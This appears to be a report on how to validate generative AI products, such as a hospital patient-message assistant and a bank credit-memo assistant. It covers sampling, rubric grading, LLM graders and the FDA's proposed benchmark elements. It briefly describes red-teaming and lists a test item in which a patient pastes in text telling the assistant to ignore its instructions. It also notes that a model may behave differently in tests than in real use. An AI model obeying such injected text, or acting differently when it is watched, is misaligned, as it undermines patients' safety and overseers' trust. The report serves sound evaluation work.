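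There is less evidence from finance. Garcia-Lorite and Merino invented a borrower with an annual income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 (40% of income) and no missed payments. They gave these facts to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, along with rules that classed debt payments of 30% to 50% of income as medium risk. They worded the request for a classification in five ways and ran each wording 100 times at each of three randomness settings. Some wordings often wrongly produced "high risk", and telling the model to review the ratio did not reliably help. When asked for a category followed by an explanation, the model sometimes wrote "high risk", worked out the ratio and then corrected itself. Results for one borrower and one small model prove little about banking in general, but a scorecard would get this calculation right every time.

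A loan officer can also change a model's estimates by describing its role differently. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), GPT was given the same facts about each loan but predicted personal loan outcomes better when researchers asked it to answer as a credit risk expert instead of as the borrower. A validator who tests the memo assistant with carefully written requests may therefore get better results than officers do.

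Some inconsistency is normal in human experts. Clinicians would also fail the standard in the pathology paper, which disqualifies a model for giving different answers to the same case. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) presented cases to clinicians and language models as ordinary descriptions, conversations and summaries. The clinicians changed their recommendations about self-care and the use of medical resources more often than the models did. A hospital could reasonably ask that the assistant be at least as consistent as its nurses, but to measure this it would have to give the nurses the same reworded messages.

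### Test questions in the training data

Most medical benchmarks are public, so their test cases may be in a model's training data. A model that recalls an answer from training may still get a similar patient's case wrong, so its score can overstate how well it will do on new cases.

Outsiders cannot check the training data, so they look for indirect signs that it included the test questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only a question's answer options and asked them to write the question. The best model produced a matching question 27% of the time and the weakest 9%. Models were also more accurate on questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 points without them.

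On these figures, leakage appears to explain only a small part of the scores. If a model can reconstruct a quarter of the questions, and its whole 7.4-point advantage on them comes from memorisation, leakage adds about two points to its overall score. For every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. However, the test can overstate or understate leakage. A capable model may work out a question from four distinctive options without having seen it, and it may also have memorised the answer to a question it cannot reconstruct.

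It is safer to test on cases that could not have been in the training data, such as patient messages the hospital has never published. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could maintain evaluation datasets. This would also keep manufacturers from choosing their own questions. Even a private test set can become less reliable with repeated use. Each time the seller tests a rented model, it sends the questions to the AI developer, so the seller needs a contract that forbids the developer from training on them. And if the seller adjusts the assistant's instructions after each test and reruns the same test, the assistant will gradually fit those 300 messages even if nobody trains on them.

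### Agents that take many steps

The sampling problem grows when the product is an agent that uses tools. Suppose the bank extends the memo assistant so that it finds the borrower's accounts, calculates ratios, searches a court register, compares the results with the bank's lending policy and files a memo, in 20 steps altogether. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is

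0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

Almost one memo in five would contain a failed step. For 99% of memos to have no failed steps, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 times. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 trials of every step without a failure.

Failures are seldom independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than 82%. If each step succeeds in exactly 99% of real runs, the share of clean runs can be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It reaches 99% when all the failures occur in the same runs, for example because a few borrowers have accounts so disorderly that every step fails on them, and falls to 80% when no two steps fail in the same run.

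The chance of a clean run can fall further if the 99% comes from testing each step separately on tidy input. In a real run, step 12 works on whatever step 11 produced. If the last ten steps succeed only 97% of the time on such input, that chance drops to 67%. But an agent that notices a failed search and tries again may still finish with a good memo.

An error can also pass from one agent to another. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, note that agents can each pass their own tests and still produce a bad result together, because nobody tested the combination. They propose recording which agents rely on which others, so that when one fails validation, the bank automatically blocks those that depend on it. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked six others. The simulation shows that the bookkeeping works, but not how often real agents fail.

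Adding a second model to check the first may help less than a bank expects if both read the same documents. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) gave several models the same retrieved material for radiology questions. The shared material mostly made correct answers more robust across the models, but robustness fell on 9 of 104 questions in one set and 3 of 65 in another, as the models' answers shifted in the same direction.

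The simplest remedy is to test whole runs. If 300 complete memos on randomly chosen borrowers contain no serious error, the bank can put the failure rate below about 1% without assuming that steps fail independently. The limits on small groups still apply, and there are more such groups because an agent that chooses among four tools at each of 20 steps can take about a trillion different paths. As Narayanan and Nagaraj observe, a validation pass certifies only the paths the tester sampled.

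### Sampling by stratum

The usual remedy for rare cases is to divide the messages into strata, or groups, and sample enough from each. The seller of the hospital assistant could test 300 urgent messages and 300 routine ones, and then weight the results by how common each kind is:

overall failure rate = sum over strata of (share of messages × failure rate in the stratum)

If the mix of strata changes, the seller can recalculate the total rate with the new shares instead of repeating the test, provided the rate within each stratum has stayed the same. The seller should therefore publish the rate for each stratum as well as the total.

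A chatbot's overall error rate can hide a higher error rate on dangerous cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compares three models on questions from patients with breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of 150 responses, but in 8% of the 50 responses to high-risk cases. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 22%. High-risk cases made up a third of this test. If they made up 2%, as at the example hospital, ChatGPT-5.5's overall figure would fall to 3.1%, even though the model would be just as likely to underestimate a dangerous case.

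The seller needs to know which strata exist and how common they are. In *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) worked this out for telephone and online triage in Germany. They started from 3.2 million assessments by the country's medical on-call service and emergency reception desks, all recorded with the same structured software. They drew 50,000 at random and grouped similar ones by computer. They kept groups with at least 30 assessments, plus smaller groups made up entirely of emergencies. From each of the 514 groups they built one typical written case, weighted by the group's size. The groups covered 96.8% of the sample.

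Doctors can review 514 cases, and a tester can use the weights to estimate how many patients an error would affect. This is an improvement on cases that experts invent. But one case per group cannot establish the failure rate within the group, for the reason given in the table above. The typical cases are also more complete than real ones, averaging 4.3 more answered questions than the assessments they came from. Afrasyab's results suggest that models perform worse when answers are missing.

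The hospital's messages are harder to sort because patients write them as free text, whereas the German service asks structured questions. If a clerk sorts the messages by their first line, a message that mentions an urgent symptom further down ends up in the routine stratum, where the seller tests only a small fraction of the messages.

### Planned changes, real logs and searches for failure

A tester can expand a good set of messages by altering them in planned ways. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for clinical AI, does this in graded levels. At the lightest level, the question uses vaguer or more casual words, such as "kidneys not great" for reduced kidney function. At the next level, it also contains true but irrelevant details, such as an old prescription. The clinical facts and the scoring rules stay the same, so any change in the quality of the answer must come from the wording or from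 chance. Pairing each message with its altered version also makes the comparison more precise, because the case is equally difficult in both.

Automatic changes need checking. For part of his study, Afrasyab had a program delete the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations to test whether models would notice the missing text. Of the 33 shortened messages he checked, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered safely, so a model that confidently answered one of those 14 had not made a mistake. Planned changes also cover only what the tester thought of. Reworded copies of 60 messages still count as only 60 cases in the formula on repeated runs.

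Garcia-Lorite and Merino recommend feeding logs of real use back into later rounds of validation, because nobody can foresee every relevant way of phrasing a task. Before launch, old messages to its nurses are the best material the hospital has, but patients may write differently once they know software will draft the answer. They may write more briefly, or ask things they would not have bothered a nurse with. Logs from a small pilot will be closer to the real mix of messages, though the hospital has to protect patients' privacy with either source.

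In a search for worst cases, often called red-teaming, a person or a second model keeps altering a case until the assistant fails. MCML (2026), a machine learning centre in Munich, describes research on medical models in which such searches reveal weaknesses that fixed benchmarks may overlook. The seller can then repair those weaknesses before patients encounter them. But if a search finds 40 bad drafts in 2,000 attempts, that does not mean the failure rate in use is 2%, because the cases were altered to cause failures. A search that finds no failures may have been a poor one. A seller therefore needs a random sample to estimate the rate, and a search to find failures too rare to appear in the sample.

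### Letting the assistant abstain

The assistant could leave doubtful messages to the nurse instead of drafting a reply to every one. Conformal methods are statistical procedures for choosing how doubtful a message must be before the assistant leaves it to the nurse, with a guarantee about the errors that remain.

The seller first needs a confidence score for each draft, for example the share of ten runs that give the same advice. It also needs a calibration set, which is a random sample of past messages with drafts that experts have marked right or wrong. The assistant shows the nurse a draft only if the score is above a threshold. For a calibration set of n messages and a target error rate α, the seller picks the lowest threshold at which

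(wrong drafts above the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 messages and a target of 1%, the threshold must be high enough that at most nine wrong drafts score above it. The chance that the next message gets a wrong draft is then no more than 1%. This holds for any language model and any confidence score, and the seller does not need access to the model's internals.

The guarantee depends on the next message being exchangeable with those in the calibration set, as if someone had shuffled all 1,000 messages and picked one to come last. If the transplant clinic joins the service or the AI developer replaces the model, the guarantee no longer holds and the seller has to calibrate again. The seller also needs experts who can agree on which drafts are wrong.

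Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the average error rate across messages. Two per cent of this hospital's messages are urgent, so the assistant could get half of those wrong and still meet the 1% target if it got everything else right. The guarantee also counts errors as a share of all messages, including those without a draft. If the assistant drafts replies to only a fifth of them, up to 5% of the drafts the nurse sees could be wrong.

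The guarantee still holds with a poor confidence score, but the threshold has to rise until the assistant hardly drafts anything, which makes the product less useful. A model's own confidence may be a poor score to use. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), small models often kept about the same confidence when a rewording with the same meaning turned a right answer into a wrong one.

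The seller can calibrate separately on urgent messages. For a 1% target, this takes at least 99 urgent messages with no wrong draft above the threshold, which is about two weeks' worth at this hospital. An ordinary 95% confidence bound of 1% takes 299 messages under the same condition. The conformal requirement is lower because its guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, and the seller's own set may contain fewer errors than is typical. For messages where one wrong draft could kill someone, the hospital should ask for the larger sample.

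## Scoring answers that have no single correct version

To decide which drafts the hospital assistant should leave to the nurse, the seller needs past drafts that experts have marked right or wrong. A sepsis score can mostly be checked against hospital records, but someone has to read and judge a drafted reply, and two careful readers may disagree.

### A patient reply and a credit memo

Suppose the woman who asks about parking and mentions her tight chest gets a draft saying that car park C is closest to the clinic, her new tablets can cause chest tightness, the feeling usually passes, and she should ring the clinic if it lasts more than two weeks. All of this could be true about the parking and the drug, but the reply is still dangerous because it does not tell her to get urgent help for a possible heart attack. One experienced nurse would tell her to call an ambulance, while another might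 phone her within minutes to ask about breathlessness and arm pain. Both responses are defensible, so the seller cannot score the draft by its resemblance to either.

Sensitivity and specificity require a count of right and wrong cases, so the tester first has to decide what counts as one case. Suppose 100 drafts contain six statements each, and 12 of the 600 statements are false. The error rate by statement is 2%. The error rate by draft is 12% if each false statement is in a different draft, but 2% if all 12 are in the same two drafts. None of these figures includes missing advice about a heart attack, because an omission is not a statement.

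Suppose the bank's memo assistant writes about a chain of bakeries that wants to borrow $3 million. The bank can check some parts of the memo now and others next year, but it can never check the rest.

| Statement in the memo | What the validator can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Cash flow covers debt payments 1.2 times | The borrower's accounts |
| One supermarket buys 40% of the bread | Letters in the bank's file |
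| Competition is the main risk | Another expert's opinion |
| Revenue should grow 5% next year | Next year's accounts |
| The bank should lend | Repayment, if the bank lends |

The bank could still back-test the revenue forecasts by comparing those in 200 memos with the borrowers' next accounts. Back-testing works less well for the recommendation, since a sound loan can go bad and a reckless one can be repaid. The figures have right answers but still need close checking, because a memo that gives the coverage as 2.1 times reads just as smoothly as one that gives it as 1.2. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), who work at the US bank Wells Fargo, warn in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* that generated text may capture a trend but badly misstate the details, especially financial numbers. They conclude that scoring such text takes either carefully designed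 metrics or expensive human annotation.

### Rubrics written by experts

Instead of one reference answer, experts can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. A grader marks every criterion as met or not met and adds up the points. Very different replies can then earn full marks. A rubric for the woman's message might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her to get urgent medical help | 10 |
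| Asks about breathlessness and spreading pain | 4 |
| Tells her not to stop the tablets on her own | 2 |
| Explains where to park | 2 |
| Uses plain, kind language | 2 |

A one-line reply that only tells her to get urgent help earns 10 of the 20 points. A friendly reply that meets the other four criteria but leaves out the urgent help also earns 10. The seller can avoid rating the two equally by making the first criterion, urgent help, compulsory, so that a reply without it fails whatever its total.

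The best-known medical test built on rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations between an AI model and a patient or clinician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced them partly by generating them with computers and partly by having people try to make models fail, and selected them for difficulty. The scores therefore do not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, each worth between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model then graded whether each answer met each criterion.

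OpenAI checked this grader against doctors. GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports. That is a modest standard if doctors often disagree. Imagine that two doctors agree on 75% of judgements, that both are equally accurate, and that their mistakes are independent. Each is then right about 85% of the time, because 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75. If a grader judged whole drafts with the same accuracy and 4% of the drafts were bad, it would flag

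0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 96% ≈ 18%

This grader would be as good as a doctor, yet its raw count would overstate the error rate more than fourfold.

The doctors' disagreements are also hard to interpret. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that 94.1% of the cases used to check the grader had exactly two doctors, so a disagreement usually left no majority. No doctor judged the same case twice, so differences between doctors cannot be separated from each doctor's own inconsistency. A hospital that builds its own rubric can avoid both problems by using three or more nurses and showing each nurse some drafts again a few weeks later.

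### Errors that the rubric does not mention

A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. Suppose a draft meets all five criteria for the woman's message but also tells her to chew 3,250 mg of aspirin, ten times the usual emergency dose. It still scores 20 out of 20. A good reply doesn't need to mention aspirin, so nobody wrote a criterion for the dose.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often this happens. They took answers written by OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study, and leave the rest unchanged. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored both versions with each benchmark's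 own rubric.

The original answer and the damaged version most often tied. Counting each tie as half a win, the original won 60% of pairs on HealthBench, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Results were little better than chance on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor for clinicians' tasks, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven. Rubrics often caught advice to wait when the patient needed care, because their writers had expected that mistake. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors they caught least, although the reviewers agreed that these mattered.

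More specific criteria help. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that required the grader to check particular facts, and ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. When they added a criterion for each type of planted error, the grader caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but it also flagged genuine studies as invented, especially those published after its training ended.

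Searching for evidence on each claim doesn't require a list of expected errors. Farrow and colleagues tried it on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, and the search flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals, so some of those flags may have been right, but a hospital would still need staff to review every flag. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the errors a model makes.

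The bank can check its figures more easily. A program can extract every number from the memo and compare it with the accounts, which are a better reference than a web search. But this check won't catch an important number that the memo left out, so an expert still has to list the figures every memo must contain.

### Scores in late 2026

Some newer tests score omissions and false statements separately. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, run by an independent testing company, gives models long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance reviewers read. An answer passes if it is complete and none of its claims contradicts the record. At the end of November 2026, the leading scores were:

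| Measure | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and without contradictions | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43.9% |
| Completeness alone | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.8% |
| Accuracy alone | GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.9% |

The best models seldom contradict the record but often leave out something they should include. A hospital that saw only the accuracy figure would think the task was nearly solved. Omissions are also harder for a nurse to catch, since she would have to read the record herself.

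Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects published results, lists a top score of 62.7 in May 2026 for a system called MDIA. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and answers written by physicians scored 43.7. Given Farrow and colleagues' results, these scores are better evidence that answers cover the expected points than that they contain few dangerous errors.

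Composite scores are even harder to use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* with a score of 58. Half of the index's weight comes from general tests of office work, software use and reasoning, and only 10% comes from a measure of how well models avoid false statements about health. The seller of the hospital assistant cannot convert that score into an error rate for patient messages.

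The public tests for finance are further from the bank's task. Artificial Analysis runs one on customer support at a financial technology company and another on quantitative questions that an analyst would answer from spreadsheets and documents, but neither involves writing a credit memo. The Artificial Analysis legal test is a better example for the bank to follow because it gives no credit to work that contains a material false statement, even if the work meets every rubric criterion. Under that rule, the bakery memo with coverage of 2.1 times would score zero, even if it described the bread market well. The bank would have to define "material", for example as any error that could change the committee's decision.

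### Counting errors by the harm they could do

A pass-or-fail rule ignores differences among failures. The seller could instead have experts sort errors into grades of harm, give each grade a weight, and add them up:

harm score = sum over grades of (weight × number of errors)

Suppose experts review 1,000 drafts from each of two versions of the hospital assistant.

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total errors | Score with weights 1, 10, 100 | Score with weights 1, 5, 20 |
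|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60 | 5 | 1 | 66 | 210 | 105 |
| Version B | 20 | 5 | 3 | 28 | 370 | 105 |

Version B makes fewer than half as many errors, but it scores much worse under the first set of weights and ties under the second. No experiment can settle which weights are right, because they express how many confusing sentences are as bad as one missed heart attack. The seller should therefore choose the weights before the test, publish the number of errors in each grade, and set a separate limit for severe errors. It should also be cautious about reading much into a difference between one severe error and three, since that could easily be chance.

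Weighting criteria by importance matters most when a model does well mainly on the minor ones. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) gave three models five clinical cases with 184 weighted criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria, but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. A hospital that counted all criteria equally would let these models' success on minor criteria offset their failures on critical ones. Five cases are too few to generalise from, and these were made difficult on purpose.

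### Comparison with clinicians

Even with a good harm score, someone must still decide how much harm is acceptable. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper suggests taking that standard from clinicians. Passages quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describe comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice".

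The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose three senior nurses read messages from 300 patients and agree on what each patient needed. The seller then has 21 ordinary nurses answer the same messages, and the panel marks their replies and the assistant's without knowing who wrote which. If the nurses' rates of unsafe replies range from 1% to 9%, with a median of 4%, an assistant with a rate of 4% matches the median nurse but still falls short of the panel's standard on 12 of the 300 messages. It is also worse than up to ten of the nurses, so patients who would have been answered by one of those ten are more likely to get an unsafe reply if the hospital switches to the assistant.

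Nurses and an assistant can make mistakes at the same rate but in different patterns. Nurses tend to make mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and different nurses make different ones. An assistant that has one drug wrong may give the same bad advice to everyone who takes it. The seller should compare the grades of harm and the subjects of the errors as well as the overall rates.

The comparison also needs a large sample. To show that the assistant's rate of unsafe replies is no more than two percentage points above a nurse's 4%, with the usual 5% risk of a false pass and an 80% chance of success if the two are truly equal, the seller needs about

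(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.02² ≈ 1,190

replies from each. The FDA concedes that some of these studies may not have enough cases for traditional measures of effectiveness, and asks how manufacturers should set sample sizes, as Innolitics reports. It has also left open whether to compare a device with generalists or specialists. The agency adds that the intended use may determine whether to measure the clinician and device as a team or the device working by itself. The hospital assistant works with a nurse, so the panel would mark its replies after the nurse had edited them.

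Doctors writing without AI got the lowest scores on the original HealthBench test, according to The Decoder. They could improve the answers of OpenAI's 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 the newest models outscored the doctors. The models' answers may be better, but a busy doctor who writes three correct sentences will also meet fewer criteria than a model that writes a page. For a fair comparison, the seller should use replies that nurses wrote in normal work, and have the panel judge whether each was safe and sufficient.

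### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If experts need five minutes to grade each draft, 10,000 drafts take them more than 800 hours. The seller may therefore use a second language model to grade the drafts. That model will miss some bad drafts and flag some good ones, so the share it flags is not the true error rate.

Suppose the grader catches 80% of bad drafts and passes 95% of good ones. If the true error rate is θ, the share it flags is

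flagged share = 0.80 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ)

The first term is the bad drafts it catches, and the second is the good drafts it flags by mistake. If it flags 8%, solving for θ gives

θ = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

For example, if 40 of 1,000 drafts are bad, the grader flags 32 of them and 48 of the 960 good ones. It flags 80 drafts in total, or 8%, and most of those are good.

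Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the version for language models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected figure is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. The example grader overstates true error rates below 20% and understates those above 20%, so two products with true error rates of 5% and 40% would seem closer together than they are.

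The seller has to estimate the 80% and the 95% from a calibration set, drafts that both experts and the grader have marked. Uncertainty in those two figures carries over to the result. In a simplified form of the calculation by Lee and colleagues, the standard error is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/g + θ² × c(1 − c)/b ] / (c + s − 1)

Here p is the share of the n drafts that were flagged, c is the share of the b bad calibration drafts that were caught, and s is the share of the g good calibration drafts that were passed. With 1,000 drafts to grade and a calibration set of 100 bad and 200 good drafts, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the 4% estimate runs from zero to about 8.5%.

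Experts who marked 300 randomly chosen drafts and found 12 bad ones would get a narrower interval, from about 2% to 6%. They also would not need to find 100 bad drafts, which would take about 2,500 random drafts at a true error rate of 4%. After reading that many, experts would know the error rate quite precisely without a grader. The seller could plant errors instead, but then the 80% would apply to planted errors rather than naturally occurring ones.

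For a single test of a product with few errors, a model grader may therefore save nothing. It becomes worthwhile if the seller can reuse the same calibration many times. Innolitics, a consultancy that builds such systems for clients and since 2024 has urged the FDA to accept them, makes this argument. It suggests that a company with 10,000 reports could have experts annotate 1,000 and train a grader to judge from then on. The argument holds as long as the grader remains equally accurate on new drafts.

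### When the grader's accuracy changes

Suppose the grader again flags 8% of drafts, but its accuracy on these drafts is unlike its accuracy in calibration. The true error rate could then be quite different:

| Bad drafts caught | Good drafts passed | True error rate if 8% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 95% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 97% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 93% | 1.4% |
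| 80% | 90% | −2.9% (impossible) |

The estimate moves by 1.5 points when the share of bad drafts the grader catches drops by 20 points, but by about 2.5 points when the share of good drafts it passes changes by two. Most drafts are good, so a small change in how the grader treats them adds or removes many flags. A seller with a limited budget should usually spend it on good drafts for the calibration set.

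Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether language models recommended products and films that were in a catalogue. For the films, the grader's accuracy on one of the two classes was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. A tester can see that a negative rate is wrong, but a wrong estimate of 1.4% would look like a good result.

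*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when testers calibrate a grader on one model's answers and reuse that calibration for another model. The correction's denominator, which was 0.75 in the example, measures how well the grader separates good answers from bad. It is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On biology exam questions, one grader scored 0.18 on answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.53 on answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Comparing the two models with a shared calibration favored the wrong one with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the same grader scored 0.64 and 0.67, and the problem was much smaller.

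A seller who replaces the model behind the hospital assistant faces the same risk, since the new model may write in a different style and make different mistakes. An alternative, PPI++, starts from the error rate experts found in the calibration set, then adjusts it by the difference between the grader's results on the calibration set and on the full test. In Fiedler's simulations, it performed better with poor graders. But it needs expert marks on answers from the model under test, so it saves much less expert work. Lee and colleagues also show that methods of this kind can be biased if the calibration cases differ from the test cases.

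### Whether the grader is independent

In a nonbinding discussion paper, the FDA asks for adjudicators who are independent of both the company that sells the device and the developer of the underlying model. According to Innolitics, the agency would expect the same independence if the adjudicator were a language model. The agency also wants companies to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and to base rubrics on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them.

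Commercial independence prevents a seller from choosing a lenient grader, but the grader may still make the same mistakes as the product. Two rival developers may have trained their models on the same medical websites, and both models may have learned the same outdated dose. If a quarter of the assistant's errors are shared in this way, a grader that misses all of those and catches 80% of the rest catches only 60% overall. With a true error rate of 4%, and with 5% of correct drafts wrongly flagged, this grader flags 7.2% of drafts. A seller who still assumes that it catches 80% of errors calculates an error rate of 2.9%.

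Voting among several graders has the same weakness. Three graders like the one in the example, deciding by majority, would catch about 90% of bad drafts and pass 99% of good ones if their mistakes were independent. If all three always made the same mistakes, they would be no better than one.

There is little direct evidence on how sharing a developer with the graded model affects a grader. Fiedler's results allow a small test because one grader, Gemma 4, came from the same family as one of the models it graded. Gemma 4 was much worse at telling good biology answers from bad ones when they came from Gemma than when they came from Qwen. But a grader from Mistral, an unrelated company, showed nearly the same gap, scoring 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so Gemma's biology answers were probably harder to judge. This is only one comparison on exam questions, so it does not show that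 a shared developer is harmless.

Using another company's grader does not fix a poor rubric either. Farrow and colleagues regraded part of their HealthBench sample with models from Google and the Chinese company Z.ai, and ties remained the most common result with both. OpenAI's original use of GPT-4.1 as the grader would not meet the FDA's suggested standard, because GPT-4.1 also graded its own answers. Its agreement with doctors is some reassurance, but a test of its accuracy on its own answers would address this problem more directly.

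A seller can run that kind of test by having experts mark drafts from several models, including one made by the grader's developer, and calculating for each model how many bad drafts the grader catches and how many good ones it passes. The sample should include facts that changed recently, where shared training data would do the most damage. The experts must not see the grader's verdict before they mark a draft. In the study of recommendations, the labelling form displayed the verdict, which could have drawn people towards agreeing with it, a risk acknowledged in the paper.

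### What confidence means for a paragraph

A sepsis score's probabilities all refer to the same event, so the hospital can check their calibration against its records. A language model's "90% confidence" in a draft could refer to the chance that every statement is true, that a panel would accept the whole draft, or that the recommended action is right. These probabilities can differ a lot. If a draft contains six statements, each with a 95% chance of being true, and errors are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95^6, or 74%. Even if all six are true, the draft may omit important advice, such as to call an ambulance.

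The model's token probabilities do not solve this, because they measure how likely the wording is, and the same correct advice can be worded in many ways. A reply of 150 tokens, each with a probability of 98%, has an overall probability of about 5%, even if every sentence in it is true.

The seller can instead ask the model to state its confidence that a nurse would accept the draft, and have experts mark a random sample. The results might look like this:

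| Stated confidence | Drafts | Acceptable to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| 80% to 94% | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Below 80% | 100 | 50 (50%) |

This model is overconfident when it states high confidence, but its confidence scores are still useful. The software can show "90%" where the model states 95% or more, and the hospital can send the last group straight to a nurse. If 83% of drafts had been acceptable in every row, the scores would not help separate good drafts from bad. The seller also needs a separate table for urgent messages, since a model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident on messages about chest pain.

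Patients see only the confidence expressed in words. The FDA proposes to test this expressed confidence, and its paper treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure, according to Innolitics. Later events can sometimes show whether the confidence was justified. The hospital could collect 200 replies that called a symptom "unlikely to be serious" and count the patients admitted with a related problem within a week. If ten were admitted, "unlikely" would correspond to a rate of about 5%. The count would miss patients who went to another hospital, and it would reflect the nurse's edits as well as the draft.

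The bank can treat forecasts in its memos the same way, for example by checking how many borrowers rated at "low" risk of losing their main customer lost that customer within a year. It doesn't need a confidence score for figures if the assistant links each one, such as "1.2 times", to the lines in the accounts that it used. The loan officer can then check the calculation faster than they could work out what 95% confidence in it means.

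## Checking whether test results carry over to real use

Suppose experts review 1,000 of the hospital assistant's drafts and judge 2% unsafe. The hospital needs to know whether that rate will hold when its own nurses use the product. The sepsis score's results depended mostly on the patients, so the hospital could check them by running the score on its own records. The assistant's results also depend on what patients choose to mention, what nurses do with the drafts, and possibly whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

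### The FDA's competency approach

Methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, according to the FDA, as quoted by Digital Health Insights. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the agency therefore considers evaluating these devices in a similar way to doctors. Medical schools and licensing boards test a sample of the abilities a doctor needs, rather than every case she might meet, and hospitals then let her practise under supervision before she works alone.

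The idea comes from proposals to regulate medical AI more like doctors. Innolitics lists three works that the FDA cites: an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and an article by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). According to Eglovitch, the FDA writes that two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. Under the studies' proposals, regulators would instead follow the stages of a medical career: training, a licensing exam, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

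The FDA's own version of the licensing model is more modest. Benchmarking, which is non-clinical testing on a large number of cases, replaces the licensing exam, clinical confirmation replaces supervised practice, and monitoring after release replaces re-evaluation. But while a doctor's licence covers any patient who comes in, the FDA would still evaluate each device for its own intended use and in proportion to its risk. Covington reads the paper as a sign that the agency does not intend to set a separate standard of evidence for generative devices.

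The seller would have to test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", and could not rely on the foundation model's results alone. The US law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that prompts, guardrails, workflow, the user interface and retrieval (the software that looks up documents for the model) can all change performance. Suppose the foundation model answers 98% of questions about drug interactions correctly, but the hospital assistant retrieves an out-of-date medication list for 5% of patients. For those patients, the model may reason correctly from the wrong list. A good filter can also make the product safer than the model alone, so the model's score can overstate or understate how well the product performs.

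### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA proposes ten elements in four groups. The table pairs each with an invented test for the hospital assistant.

| Group | Element | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating | A patient mentions chest tightness only in her third message |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A patient pleads for a prescription, or pastes in text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions |
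| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | A question on which the guidelines changed last year |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge and fidelity to the task | A common painkiller for a patient who is pregnant |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Whether the draft asks about breathlessness before settling on a cause |
| Clinical proficiency | Handling quantities | A child's dose by weight, with the weight in pounds where the record expects kilograms |
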